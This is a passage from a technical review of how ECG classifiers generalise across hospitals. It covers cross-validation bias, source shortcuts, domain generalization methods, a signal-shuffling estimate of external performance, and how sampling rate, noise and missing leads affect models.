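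For the neural networks, they resampled each recording to 250 readings per second, scaled it to between 0 and 1, and cropped or padded it to 4,096 readings, about 16 seconds. They divided the padding at random between the two ends, which hides where a short recording starts, but its length can still be inferred from the total amount of padding.

The diagnoses remained closely tied to the source. Ranking all 103,438 ECGs only by their source's rate of atrial flutter, a fast rhythm of the heart's upper chambers, gives an AUROC of 0.79 for that diagnosis. Much of this association may come from differences in labelling. Flutter is more than four times as common as atrial fibrillation in Chapman and Ningbo, while fibrillation is between 3 and 25 times as common as flutter in the other four sources. Patients are unlikely to differ that much between sources, and doctors can easily disagree about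 how to label these two related rhythms.

### Measuring the error of an estimate

Leinonen and colleagues used four algorithms. The ResNet, a convolutional network, came from the second-placed entry in the 2020 PhysioNet Challenge, and the transformer, which relates distant parts of a signal to each other, came from the winning entry. The two simpler algorithms, logistic regression and XGBoost (an ensemble of decision trees), received only age, sex and 20 measurements from lead II.

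The team set one source aside to play the new hospital. On the other four, they ran both 4-fold and leave-source-out cross-validation. They then trained a final model on all four and tested it on the fifth. The error of an estimate is

e = (AUROC from cross-validation) − (AUROC at the new source),

so a positive error means that the estimate was too optimistic. Each source took its turn as the new one, which gave five errors per method. With μ for their mean and σ for their standard deviation, the overall error is √(μ² + σ²).

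They averaged the AUROC over the 17 labels in two ways. The macro average is the mean of the AUROCs for the individual labels. The micro average is a single AUROC calculated from the pooled predictions for all labels. It is therefore also higher when a model gives higher scores to common diagnoses than to rare ones, but different diagnoses may be common at the next hospital. The table gives each mean error, with its standard deviation in brackets.

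| Algorithm | Macro, 4-fold | Macro, leave-source-out | Micro, 4-fold | Micro, leave-source-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 0.112 (0.113) | −0.006 (0.137) | 0.126 (0.061) | 0.001 (0.081) |
| Transformer | 0.040 (0.026) | −0.030 (0.034) | 0.062 (0.043) | −0.022 (0.058) |
| Logistic regression | 0.047 (0.041) | 0.001 (0.045) | 0.180 (0.094) | 0.008 (0.144) |
| XGBoost | 0.068 (0.033) | 0.004 (0.026) | 0.088 (0.096) | −0.005 (0.103) |

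K-fold cross-validation overestimated the macro AUROC by 0.04 to 0.11 and the micro AUROC by 0.06 to 0.18. Leave-source-out cross-validation was nearly accurate on average. Its errors varied more than those of k-fold in seven of the eight comparisons, but its overall error was smaller in all eight.

### Why the bias is small and the spread is large

Both results follow largely from the design. Let dᵢ be a model's AUROC at source i when that source is new, and assume that it makes no difference whether the model trained on three other sources or four. With D for the average of the five values, the leave-source-out estimate for source i is the mean of the other four, (5D − dᵢ)/4. Its error is therefore

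(5D − dᵢ)/4 − dᵢ = 1.25·(D − dᵢ).

Over the five sources, these errors cancel exactly. The K-fold estimate is almost the same whichever source is new, so its error is a constant minus dᵢ, and the leave-source-out errors should spread 1.25 times as widely as the K-fold errors. In the table, that ratio averages 1.22. A difficult hospital adds to the leave-source-out error in two ways when it is the new hospital, because the true score is low and the estimate, which comes from four easier hospitals, is high.

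The near-zero bias mainly shows that training on three sources instead of four reduces accuracy only slightly. The estimate for any one new hospital can still be far off, typically by 0.14 for the ResNet's macro AUROC.

More patients would not solve this. For K sources with M patients each, Geras and Sutton split the variance of the leave-source-out estimate into three parts:

(1/K²M)·Σσₖ² + ((M − 1)/K²M)·Σωₖ + (1/K²)·Σγₖₗ.

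σₖ² is the variance of the error on a single patient from source k, ωₖ is the covariance between the errors on two patients from that source, and γₖₗ is the covariance between the errors on patients from two different sources. As M grows, the first part shrinks to zero, but the second approaches Σωₖ/K², which only adding hospitals can reduce. Patients at one hospital share its machines and labelling practices, so a model tends to do well or badly on all of them together. Geras and Sutton also prove that no unbiased estimate of this variance exists, so a confidence interval from a single run needs extra assumptions.

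### How much of the overestimate is a shortcut

Leinonen and colleagues also ran 5-fold cross-validation within one source at a time and tested each model on the other four. As with the Brigham and Keio networks, recognising the source cannot have helped, so the overestimate must have other causes.

With only one training source, K-fold still overestimated the macro AUROC by an average of 0.045 for logistic regression and 0.068 for XGBoost across the five sources, almost the same as with four. For the transformer, the overestimate was larger with one source (0.060) than with four (0.040). The results for these three algorithms show no sign that pooling hospitals made K-fold more misleading. Only the ResNet fits the shortcut explanation, since its overestimate rose from 0.048 with one source to 0.112 with four. But the standard deviation of 0.113 over five sources suggests that one or two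 of them produced most of that rise.

*DeepArrhythmia* (2026) likewise found that the drop in performance between datasets depends heavily on the data. Its model scored a micro-averaged F1 between 0.90 and 0.98 on four datasets when trained and tested on the same dataset, but its performance varied widely when it was trained on one and tested on another. A plain neural network and a classifier using hand-chosen measurements succeeded and failed on the same pairs of datasets.

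### A classifier as a test for differences between sources

Leave-source-out cross-validation is only worthwhile if the sources differ systematically. As a quick check, Leinonen and colleagues trained the ResNet to predict a recording's source on 70% of the pooled data and tested it on the other 30%. If the sources were interchangeable, the network's accuracy could not exceed the 42.4% it would get by always predicting the largest source.

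| Input | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Always naming the largest source | 0.424 |
| Diagnoses only | 0.625 |
| ECG, age and sex | 0.969 |
| ECG, age, sex and diagnoses | 0.973 |

The network identified the source from the diagnoses alone in many cases, although it assigned more Georgia ECGs to Chapman and Ningbo than to Georgia. With the ECG, it almost always identified the source correctly, and adding the diagnoses hardly helped.

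The two middle rows correspond to the two conditions for a shortcut, a source–label association and a detectable cue. It is not entirely clear how much of the cue comes from the signal, because the network also received the patient's age, and Shandong's patients were on average 8 to 13 years younger than those of the other sources. But age and sex overlap far too much between the sources to explain 97% accuracy. The check takes little effort, and the team recommends it as standard practice. It measures just whether the source can be decoded, so a high score is only a reason to run leave-source-out cross-validation.

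### Two methods for unseen hospitals

In the master's thesis *Enhancing Cross-Hospital Generalizability of Deep Learning Models in ECG Classification* (University of Turku), Bektanov (2025) later used the same five sources to test whether special training methods reduce the loss of performance at a new hospital. Bektanov added two methods to the ResNet and compared them with ordinary training.

Domain-adversarial training, which several Chagas teams had used, trains the encoder to make the source hard to predict. MixStyle instead blurs the differences between sources. Inside a network, each detector produces a trace of its responses along the ECG, and the mean and spread of that trace often reflect the recording conditions more than the heart. For an ECG x and a partner x̃ from another source, MixStyle computes

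- β = λ·μ(x) + (1 − λ)·μ(x̃),
- γ = λ·σ(x) + (1 − λ)·σ(x̃),

and replaces the trace with γ·(x − μ(x))/σ(x) + β. The shape of the trace stays the same, but its level and spread now lie between those of two sources. The weight λ is drawn at random for each ECG. Bektanov applied this in the network's first two layers, where earlier research had located most source-specific information.

In each experiment, four sources supplied the training and validation data and the fifth supplied the test data. Bektanov repeated the comparison with 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the available data. The table gives macro AUROCs for the runs that used all the data, with the strength of the adversarial term set to 0.05, a value taken from an earlier study.

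| Held-out source | Ordinary training | Domain-adversarial | Gain across the four data sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPSC | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0 to 0.02 |
| Shandong | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0 to 0.02 |
| Georgia | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0 |
| PTB and PTB-XL | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0 |
| Chapman and Ningbo | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0 |

Domain-adversarial training helped at two of the five sources, by at most 0.02. Most of that gain disappeared when Bektanov instead chose the adversarial strength by validation score. At CPSC, a gain of 0.01 remained with all the data, but there was no gain with less. At Shandong, the method then did no better than ordinary training at two data sizes and 0.01 worse at the other two. MixStyle, which Bektanov tested only at Shandong, did not beat ordinary training even with tuning. It equalled ordinary training with a quarter of the data and scored 0.01 to 0.03 lower at the other data sizes.

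Bektanov concludes that domain-adversarial training shows some promise. The thesis's results make even that doubtful, because changes that should not matter moved the scores by as much as the method did. At CPSC, different batch sizes (the number of ECGs processed per training step) gave scores from 0.88 to 0.92 in no clear order. With the adversarial term at 0.001, which nearly switches it off, the full-data score was 0.91, halfway between ordinary training and the best result. With only 5% or 10% of the data, the method scored higher in three comparisons, lower in four and the same in three, with differences of up to 0.02 either way. Each score comes from a single run, so it is impossible to tell how much of a 0.02 gain is chance.

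Comparing the two Turku studies also suggests caution. Leinonen and colleagues reported a K-fold score of about 0.97 for the ResNet and a mean overestimate of 0.112, which implies an average of about 0.86 at new sources. In the thesis, the same architecture averaged 0.93 with ordinary training on the same collections. Details of the training run evidently matter more than either method.

The tuning failed because Bektanov's validation data came from the training hospitals, where every strength from 0.01 to 1 scored between 0.95 and 0.97, so the validation score could not be used to tell which setting would work best at a new hospital. Extending leave-source-out to tuning, by choosing settings on a second held-out source, would be more informative, but it would leave only three of the five sources for training.

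### Similar results in other studies

Earlier comparisons had also found little benefit from training methods designed to help models work on unfamiliar data. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) tested such methods on image collections under identical conditions, and ordinary training did as well as eight alternatives, including domain-adversarial training. In *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021), no method consistently beat ordinary training on chest X-rays, and many did significantly worse.

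*Towards Domain Generalization for ECG and EEG Classification* (2023) proposes a method, BioDG, that classified ECGs better than ordinary training did but was no less sensitive to a change of source. On unseen databases, BioDG had a macro-averaged F1 of 22.4%, compared with 14.6% for ordinary training and between 4.6% and 12.6% for four established methods. On familiar databases, BioDG scored 38.5% and ordinary training scored 24.2%. BioDG therefore kept 58% of its score on unseen databases, while ordinary training kept 61%.

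Newer work has found much the same. *Rethinking Time Series Domain Generalization via Structure-Stratified Calibration* (2026) reports results for CORAL, which makes the correlations between features similar across sources, in classifying sleep stages. CORAL was 0.6 percentage points less accurate than the baseline in tests that left out one source at a time, and 0.6 points more accurate on six external datasets. Developers still adopt such methods. *HeartBeatAI* (2026), a system for detecting abnormal heart rhythms, uses MixStyle to smooth out the signatures of recording devices.

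### What a held-out hospital can miss

A low score at a held-out hospital combines the effects of every difference between that hospital and the others. If Chapman and Ningbo label as flutter what other hospitals call fibrillation, a model trained elsewhere will lose accuracy there even if it reads the heartbeats perfectly. Differences can also raise a score. Models trained on any one of the PhysioNet sources scored highest at Shandong, where partly predicted rhythm labels may have made the test easier.

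A high leave-source-out score can also mislead, because the held-out hospital may share the shortcut. Suppose hospitals A, B, C and D all record their sickest patients at the bedside, on a portable machine with heavier filtering. If each hospital records 60% of diseased patients and 20% of healthy ones that way, a model that only recognises the portable machine has an AUROC of 0.70 at every hospital, including the one left out. This is the same AUROC that the model that recognised hospitals had under K-fold.

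The five public sources have much in common. Three are Chinese and supply 71% of the ECGs. China and Germany both have 50-hertz mains, so only the Georgia recordings should contain 60-hertz interference. Newer studies with more sites can also test a model on hospitals similar to those it was trained on. *A Vision Transformer for ECG-Based Detection of Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction* (2026) reserved three of its ten sites, with 4,092 patients, for external validation, but each of the three belongs to a health system that also supplied training sites. Sites in one system may buy the same machines and follow the same recording protocol, so a shortcut learned at the training sites could still work at the test sites. Leaving out a whole health system, or every recording from one manufacturer, would be a stricter test.

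## Estimating the shortcut by shuffling the signal

Leave-source-out cross-validation needs recordings from several hospitals, and many developers have only one collection. Ong Ly, Unnikrishnan and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut learning in medical AI hinders generalization*, proposed a way to estimate from one collection how well a model would do elsewhere. For an ECG, it works as follows:

1. Train a network on the ordinary recordings and measure its AUROC on held-out patients from the same collection (the source AUROC).
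2. Put the readings within each lead into random order, which breaks up every P wave, QRS complex and T wave. No reading moves to another lead.
3. Reset the network and train it on the shuffled recordings, with a new random order in every pass through the data. Then measure its AUROC on shuffled recordings from the held-out patients.
4. Calculate: estimated external AUROC = source AUROC − shuffled AUROC + 0.5.

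Ong Ly and colleagues reason that doctors read an ECG from the order and shape of its waves, which mean the same at every hospital. If the data contained no hidden cues, shuffling would leave nothing to learn and the second network would score 0.5. They therefore treat any excess over 0.5 as shortcut learning, and the formula subtracts it.

To use shuffling, a developer does not need to know what the cue is, or which cohort each ECG came from, which the cohort-only baseline requires. The later audit by Drenkow and colleagues can examine only attributes that somebody has recorded, such as image height. It ranks them by risk and can use an artificial attribute to estimate an upper limit on the accuracy loss each might cause.

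### Results on five kinds of data

Ong Ly and colleagues tested the method on 13 datasets from 207,487 patients. The table gives one result for each kind of data, except X-rays, which have two. Differences of 0.01 from the formula are due to rounding.

| Training data | External data | Source AUROC | Shuffled AUROC | Estimate | Actual external AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, Boston | Stanford | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
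| Chest X-rays for COVID-19, public collection | Toronto | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| CT scans for interstitial lung disease, Toronto | Another Toronto department | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Lung sounds, public collection | Jordan | 0.97 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Discharge notes, Boston | Toronto | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| ECGs, PTB-XL | LUDB, Russia | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.70 |

Across all the datasets, the estimate was too low by an average of 0.04, while the source AUROC was too high by 0.20. Overestimates and underestimates partly cancel in that 0.04, and the average absolute error is 0.05. The external scores range only from 0.58 to 0.77, so guessing their average of 0.68 every time would give an average error of only 0.06. When the ECGs are excluded, the method's average absolute error falls to 0.03, which is clearly better than the constant guess.

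For the ECGs, a five-layer convolutional network learned to recognise two groups of diagnoses in PTB-XL: conduction disturbance, which includes first-degree block, and hypertrophy, an enlargement of the heart's chambers or thickening of their walls. The external test used 157 patients from the Lobachevsky University database (LUDB), and its AUROC of 0.70 had a 95% interval of 0.62 to 0.79. The estimate of 0.52 is well below that interval, so the small sample cannot explain the error.

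That error of 0.18 is three times the next largest and almost as large as the error of the source AUROC, which was 0.20 too high and which shuffling was meant to improve on. A developer who trusted the shuffling estimate would have discarded the network as useless outside PTB-XL, although it did much better than chance in Russia.

### What survives shuffling

Shuffling changes the order of the voltages but not their values. Each invented trace below shows one heartbeat as ten readings in millivolts.

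| Patient | Readings in order | After shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 0, 0.1, 0, 1.0, −0.3, 0, 0.2, 0.3, 0, 0 | 0.3, 0, 0, −0.3, 0.1, 0, 1.0, 0, 0.2, 0 |
| First-degree block | 0.1, 0, 0, 1.0, −0.3, 0, 0.2, 0.3, 0, 0 | 0, −0.3, 0, 0.2, 0, 0.1, 0, 0.3, 1.0, 0 |
| Hypertrophy | 0, 0.1, 0, 2.4, −0.3, 0, 0.2, 0.3, 0, 0 | 0, 0.2, 2.4, 0, −0.3, 0, 0, 0.3, 0.1, 0 |
| Healthy, machine adds 0.1 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.1, 1.1, −0.2, 0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.4, 0.1, 1.1, 0.1, −0.2, 0.1, 0.3, 0.1, 0.2, 0.1 |

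In first-degree block, the P wave comes too long before the QRS complex. The healthy patient and the one with the block have the same ten values, so shuffling makes them indistinguishable. The method works as intended here because shuffling removes a real sign of disease. But shuffling preserves both the tall spike of hypertrophy and the machine's offset, so the formula counts both as shortcuts.

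Voltage is central to how doctors recognise hypertrophy. Of 36 recommended ECG criteria for thickening of the left ventricle, 22 use QRS voltages, according to *Models for improved diagnosis of left ventricular hypertrophy*. One of the most common is the Sokolow-Lyon index, which *Evaluating ECG Criteria for Diagnosing Left Ventricular Hypertrophy in Anabolic-Androgenic Steroid Users* gives as

depth of the S wave in V1 + height of the R wave in V5 or V6 ≥ 3.5 millivolts.

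The R wave is the upward spike of the QRS complex and the S wave is the dip after it. In a clean recording, the index usually needs only the lowest reading in V1 and the highest in V5 or V6, and shuffling changes neither. Normalisation also preserved this information, because Ong Ly and colleagues scaled each lead with a single population-wide mean and standard deviation, so unusually high voltages remained unusually high.

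The labels make the problem worse. Wagner, Strodthoff and colleagues (2020) explain in *PTB-XL, a large publicly available electrocardiography dataset* that cardiologists or ECG machines made the diagnoses by interpreting the recordings. A label of hypertrophy therefore often means that a person or program found high voltages, so a network that learns to recognise those voltages has learned part of the label's definition.

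Some conduction disturbances also remain detectable after shuffling. The most common one in PTB-XL, with 1,626 ECGs, is left anterior fascicular block, which makes the QRS complex point mostly downwards in leads II, III and aVF. This still affects the balance of positive and negative readings after shuffling. A complete bundle branch block widens the QRS complex, for example from 80 to 140 milliseconds. At 75 beats per minute, this raises the share of readings within the complex from 10% to 17.5%.

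The published algorithm also shuffles all twelve leads in the same random order, so the twelve voltages from each instant stay together. The network can still use them to compute the direction of the heart's electrical activity at that instant.

Shuffling destroys many cues to the source. Mains hum at 50 hertz and hum of equal strength at 60 hertz look the same once the readings are out of order. Shuffling would also remove the frequency bands that identified the collections in the Chagas competition. It preserves cues such as a constant offset, the strength of the noise, the size of the voltage steps and the amount of zero padding.

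*Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers* (2023) describes a heartbeat classifier that relied on the mean of the signal, which shuffling preserves. So the shuffled score of 0.88 may well include shortcuts, but it also includes real signs of disease, in unknown proportions. It leaves out any shortcut that depends on frequency.

Ong Ly and colleagues checked part of this by taking the networks they had trained on shuffled data and testing them on shuffled external data. The AUROC averaged 0.52, close to chance. It was 0.60 for ECGs and between 0.45 and 0.53 in every other external test. The shuffled ECG network therefore seems to have learned something that carries over to Russian patients, as voltage signs of hypertrophy should. But with 157 patients, the 0.60 is uncertain by about 0.09 in either direction.

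Replacing the 0.5 in the formula with this 0.60 would raise the estimate to 0.62, at the bottom of the interval for the actual score. But a developer who could make that correction would already have external data and would not need the estimate.

A similar check on photographs of cattle also found that simple distributions can help predict the class in external data. In *Classification of Foot-and-Mouth and Lumpy Skin Disease in Cattle*, a classifier given only a histogram of each picture's colours had a balanced accuracy of 0.535 on external images, where chance was 0.333. The colours could reflect the diseases themselves or photographic practices common to both collections, and the score alone cannot show which.

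### Subtracting one AUROC from another

The formula can be badly wrong even when the shuffled network has learned only to recognise the source. In the earlier example of hospitals A and B, recognising the hospital gave an AUROC of 0.72. Suppose the shuffled network also scores 0.72.

| | Strong signs of disease | Weak signs of disease |
|---|---|---|
| Source AUROC, using heartbeat and hospital | 0.97 | 0.78 |
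| Estimate from the formula | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| AUROC at a third hospital | 0.96 | 0.65 |

The formula subtracts 0.22, which is everything the hospital could contribute on its own. That is far too much when the heartbeat already shows the disease clearly, because the hospital then adds only 0.01.

In the X-ray study by Zech and colleagues, subtracting the hospital-only score from the pooled network's score in the same way would predict a score of 0.57 at a new hospital, but the network scored 0.815 in Indiana.

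Ong Ly and colleagues acknowledge that a model is less likely to depend on a shortcut when the true sign is easier to detect, and give the example of metal hips on a CT scan, but their formula does not account for this. The shuffled score measures what a second network can learn when only the shortcut is available. It does not show what the first network uses. Finding that out requires changing the association while keeping the model fixed, as Mussabayeva and colleagues do.

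### An external test on the same make of machine

The fall from 0.90 to 0.70 is also hard to interpret. Ong Ly and colleagues describe both ECG datasets as recorded on machines from the Swiss company Schiller, so the external test did not change the manufacturer, though the equipment was not identical. Wagner and colleagues count 11 types of device at 51 sites in PTB-XL. LUDB was recorded on a single model, the Cardiovit AT-101, in 2017 and 2018, more than twenty years after PTB-XL, according to Kalyakulina, Yusipov and colleagues (2021) in *Lobachevsky University Electrocardiography Database*.

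Any shortcut based on PTB-XL's devices could still have worked in Russia if the newer Schiller model leaves the same cue in its recordings. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* warns of such shared cues in X-rays. The 0.70 might therefore be higher than the network would score on another company's machines.

Other features of the Russian test could have lowered the score. All 157 patients had hypertrophy, a conduction disturbance or both:

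- 91 had only hypertrophy;
- 15 had only a conduction disturbance;
- 51 had both.

The AUROC for hypertrophy therefore compares 142 patients with 15 others, and these sample sizes alone make it uncertain by about ±0.12. Those 15 were also ill, and telling two heart conditions apart may be harder than telling a diseased heart from a healthy one.

The "hypertrophy" label also covers a different mix of conditions in the two collections. In PTB-XL, 2,137 of the 2,655 ECGs with that label show thickening of the left ventricle, and 427 show enlargement of the left atrium, one of the upper chambers. In the full LUDB collection of 200 ECGs, the two are about equally common, at 108 and 102. Atrial enlargement mainly changes the small P wave, so a network trained mostly on ECGs with ventricular thickening could easily miss it. That would lower the external score even if the network had learned no shortcut.

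### Errors that Ong Ly and colleagues expect

Ong Ly and colleagues accept that some real medical information survives shuffling, and give this as one reason their estimates tend to be too low. They also point out that what counts as a shortcut can be debatable. For example, obesity raises the risk of an enlarged heart and may change the overall brightness of an X-ray. A model that used this link would be right about many patients, but would lose accuracy in a population with less obesity.

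The method can also give an estimate that is too high. It misses any cue that depends on the arrangement of the data without changing the distribution of values. It does not account for changes unrelated to such cues, such as a switch from CT to MRI. The developer must make a serious effort to train the shuffled network, because a badly trained one scores near 0.5 and makes the dataset look free of bias. For these reasons, Ong Ly and colleagues warn against treating the estimate as a lower limit on external performance.

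They suggest replacing shuffling with another transformation where specialists know enough about the task, such as masking the lungs in a test of pneumonia detection. For ECGs, a developer could blank out the heartbeats and keep the stretches between them, which would preserve mains hum and much of the filtering. The spacing of the blanks would still reveal the heart rate and rhythm, so this method would work better for models that detect hypertrophy than for those that detect atrial fibrillation.

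Ong Ly and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.80 between source scores and shuffled scores across their datasets, and suggest that high reported accuracy may therefore come mainly from shortcuts. The ECG result allows another explanation, which is that a disease with strong signs may be easy to detect in the ordinary recording and also leave more traces in the distribution of values.

### Pooling chest X-rays from two hospitals

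Developers often combine data from several hospitals, hoping that a network will ignore features specific to each one. Ong Ly and colleagues tried this with chest X-rays from Boston, Stanford and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), using five diagnoses.

| Trained on | Source AUROC | Shuffled AUROC | External AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 0.85 | 0.63 | Stanford 0.73, NIH 0.76 |
| Stanford | 0.79 | 0.57 | Boston 0.77, NIH 0.76 |
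| Boston and Stanford | 0.82 | 0.61 | NIH 0.77 |
| Boston and NIH | 0.85 | 0.68 | Stanford 0.69 |

Pooling the Boston and Stanford images gave a shuffled score between the two hospitals' separate scores, and improved the result at the NIH by only 0.01. Adding NIH images to the Boston ones raised the shuffled score and lowered the AUROC at Stanford from 0.73 to 0.69. Ong Ly and colleagues suggest that the network may first identify the hospital and then apply the shortcuts that work there.

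A network would benefit from doing so because about 17% of the Boston images show an enlarged heart, compared with 2.5% of the NIH images. But part of the loss at Stanford may come from having less training data, since the pooled Boston and NIH set held 172,562 images, fewer than half of the 377,095 available from Boston alone.

Bender and colleagues, drawing on their work on scanners, similarly expect data from many devices to help only if the sample is large enough and each device contributes a balanced mix of healthy and diseased people. Ong Ly and colleagues cite one encouraging case, a COVID-19 model trained across 20 hospitals that had an AUROC above 0.92 and did well at independent sites. They still recommend keeping some hospitals entirely out of training.

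## What happens to a model when the sampling rate, noise or leads change

Changing one property of a recording, such as its sampling rate, is a narrower test than shuffling the ECG, which destroys most of its structure at once. Because the patient and everything else about the recording stay the same, any change in the model's output must come from that property.

A model can use a property as a shortcut only if changing that property changes the model's output. If adding mains hum to a recording never changes the diagnosis, the model does not rely on hum. But a changed output does not prove a shortcut, because the alteration may have hidden signs of disease or produced a kind of signal absent from training. The direction of the change can help distinguish these explanations. In the earlier example of hospitals A and B, a network that recognises A's filtering multiplies the odds of disease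 by 8.1. Applying A's filtering to B's recordings would therefore raise every patient's score, for example from 0.10 to 0.47. Lost detail would more likely raise some scores and lower others.

Such experiments also need a repeat recording for comparison. In the test of atrial fibrillation risk classes described earlier, *Temporal Variability and Influence of Measurement Conditions* (Hamada, Amemiya and colleagues, 2026) attached 26 electrodes to each of 30 people and changed the recording positions only by switching cables. Recording from chest electrodes one rib space lower shifted the result by two or three of the four risk classes in 7 people, recording one space higher did so in 5, and repeating the standard recording did so in 4. Most of those shifts may therefore have been unrelated to electrode position. The software always gave the same class when it analysed the same stored file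 twice.

Simulating lead misplacement avoids variation between recordings. *LVCG* (2026) presents a model that represents the ECG as electrical activity in three-dimensional space, and tests it by mathematically rotating the lead directions. Moderate rotations barely changed its accuracy, while extreme ones, such as 150 degrees, lowered it sharply. Real misplacement may distort the signal in ways that a rotation does not.

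### Sampling rate: lost detail or an unfamiliar format

A lower sampling rate can harm a model by removing fast detail that no later step can restore and by changing the number of readings per heartbeat. The pattern detectors in a convolutional network each cover a fixed number of readings. If a network built for 500 readings per second received 400 without conversion, every heartbeat would appear a fifth shorter, and a heart rate of 75 beats per minute would look like 94.

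Three scores would separate these effects:

- *a*, from training and testing at 500 readings per second;
- *b*, from training and testing at 100;
- *c*, from training at 500 and testing on signals stored at 100 and interpolated back to 500.

The difference *a* − *b* measures how much the score drops because of lost detail, provided that the network's design suits both rates. The difference *b* − *c* measures how much it drops because of a mismatch between training and use, since both scores come from signals with the same detail. The two main studies of sampling rate trained a new network for each rate, so they measured only the first kind of difference.

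In *Enhancing ECG-based heart age*, Ansari, Qaraqe and colleagues (2024) used PTB-XL to train two convolutional networks to estimate a person's age from an ECG: AttiaNet, with about 600,000 parameters, and ResNet1D, with about 7 million. An estimate well above the true age is associated with heart disease. Raising the sampling rate from 100 to 500 Hz lowered AttiaNet's mean squared error from 112.7 to 102.1, which reduced its root mean squared error from 10.6 to 10.1 years. ResNet1D's mean squared error fell from 148.4 at 100 Hz to 103.4 at 300 Hz, then rose to about 110 at 500 Hz.

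Ansari and colleagues conclude that accurate estimates need 300 to 500 readings per second, but they made the signals at 200, 300 and 400 by interpolating the copy stored at 100, so these contain no additional detail. ResNet1D's 30% improvement must therefore have come from the signal's format. Its detectors cover 17 readings. At 100 readings per second that is 170 milliseconds, which takes in a whole QRS complex, but at 300 it is only 57 milliseconds, so the detectors can pick out parts of the complex. Only AttiaNet's smaller gain could reflect detail lost at lower rates, and even AttiaNet improved sharply between 100 and the interpolated 200.

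Singstad and Muten (2025) found the opposite in *Assessing the Impact of Downsampled ECGs and Alternative Loss Functions*. They took 81,327 ten-second ECGs from seven public databases and trained separate networks to recognise 30 diagnoses at 25, 50, 75, 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500 readings per second. Accuracy and F1 score peaked near 75 readings per second, with an F1 score of 0.420 and an AUROC of 0.832. They suggest that the ratio between detector width and sampling rate was best there, although widening the detectors at higher rates did not help as much as lowering the rate.

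A signal sampled at 75 readings per second cannot properly represent mains hum at 50 or 60 hertz. If the networks had depended heavily on hum to recognise the database, their scores should have fallen at that rate, but they rose. This is only indirect evidence against such a shortcut, because the improved format could have outweighed its loss. The cross-validation also mixed the seven databases, so other cues to the source remained useful, and there was no external test.

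Other work suggests that many tasks don't need a high sampling rate. *A novel approach to classification of ECG arrhythmia types with latent ODEs* (2025) reports AUROCs of 0.984, 0.978 and 0.976 at 360, 90 and 45 Hz. *ECGXtract* (2025), which measures features such as the lengths of waves, gave very similar results at 100 and 500 Hz. *Electrocardiogram sampling frequency for the optimal performance of complexity analysis* found that 125 Hz worked best for a method based on the complexity of the signal. The best rate depends on the method as well as the information in the ECG.

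Ansari and colleagues also created a mismatch between training and use, apparently unintentionally. They applied a ResNet1D trained on Brazilian ECGs to the German recordings in PTB-XL. Its error was 154.2, compared with 104.6 for the same design trained on PTB-XL. They attribute the difference to ethnicity. But the network worked at 400 readings per second, and the German signals at that rate were interpolated and contained nothing above 50 hertz. The populations, the machines and the amount of detail all changed together. Retraining the network's last layers on 125 German ECGs reduced the error to about 118, closing almost three-quarters of the gap.

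### Missing waves, added noise and random crops

Loose electrodes and faulty machines can also remove parts of a signal. Ansari and colleagues imitated this by training AttiaNet on ECGs in which they masked either random stretches or particular waves, masking each lead independently with a probability of 0.25. At 100 samples per second, masking the QRS complex raised the error by about 8%, and masking random stretches did less harm. At 500 samples per second, most kinds of masking left the error unchanged or lowered it.

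This is a mild test, because a masked wave remained visible in nine of the twelve leads on average and the network had a chance to adapt to the gaps during training. A network trained only on complete recordings could perform much worse when an electrode comes loose.

The team then tried several forms of augmentation, which randomly alters the training recordings to make them more varied. Turning ECGs upside down or reversing them in time did not help AttiaNet, and doing both made its performance worse. Training on a randomly placed eight-second piece of each ten-second recording lowered the error from 102.1 to 93.0, and random two-second pieces lowered it to 99.2. Random cropping also helped when parts of the signal were missing.

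Singstad and Muten tried adding random noise and slow baseline drift, and saw no significant improvement. But both teams tested on the collections they had trained on. Making a model less sensitive to a machine's noise improves its score little in such a test, because the same machines recorded the test patients. Noise augmentation might still have helped at another hospital, and cropping might not have.

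### From twelve hospital leads to one

Handheld recorders, smartwatches and adhesive patches usually record only one or two leads. Most foundation models for ECGs have twelve fixed inputs, so developers fill the missing leads with zeros. In August 2026, Coppola, Fiorini and colleagues (2026), in *An ECG foundation model for zero-shot transfer*, introduced RELAY, a model that takes only the leads that exist. They pretrained it on 9.2 million twelve-lead ECGs as follows:

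1. Cut every lead into short segments and sort the segments into clusters with similar properties.
2. For each ECG, draw a random number of leads from one to twelve and leave out the rest.
3. Link all segments within a lead, and link segments from different leads that were simultaneous.
4. Hide some segments and train the network to predict their clusters from the others.

The team then repeated the process, using the network's own embeddings to form better clusters. A missing lead only makes the graph smaller. RELAY also receives no information about which lead is which.

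The team compared RELAY with seven published models. They trained each model's encoder and diagnostic head together on complete twelve-lead ECGs, then tested the model on fewer leads without retraining. The table shows macro AUROC on a scale from 0 to 1, converted from the team's percentages. The first five rows are averages over 24 classification tests in which the team removed leads from hospital ECGs, and the last two use recordings from real devices.

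| Input | RELAY | Best other model | Range of the other seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| All twelve leads | 0.880 | 0.897 | 0.860–0.897 |
| Lead I | 0.759 | 0.747 | 0.527–0.747 |
| Lead II | 0.777 | 0.755 | 0.570–0.755 |
| One random lead | 0.750 | 0.691 | 0.535–0.691 |
| Two random leads | 0.803 | 0.771 | 0.595–0.771 |
| Handheld recorder | 0.876 | 0.808 | 0.413–0.808 |
| Adhesive patch | 0.815 | 0.704 | 0.481–0.704 |

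RELAY ranked fifth of the eight models with twelve leads. It had the best average in every test with fewer leads, but on lead I its advantage was only 0.012 and its own score fell by 0.121. Its advantage was much larger on the real devices, although their labels cover only heart rhythm and extra beats.

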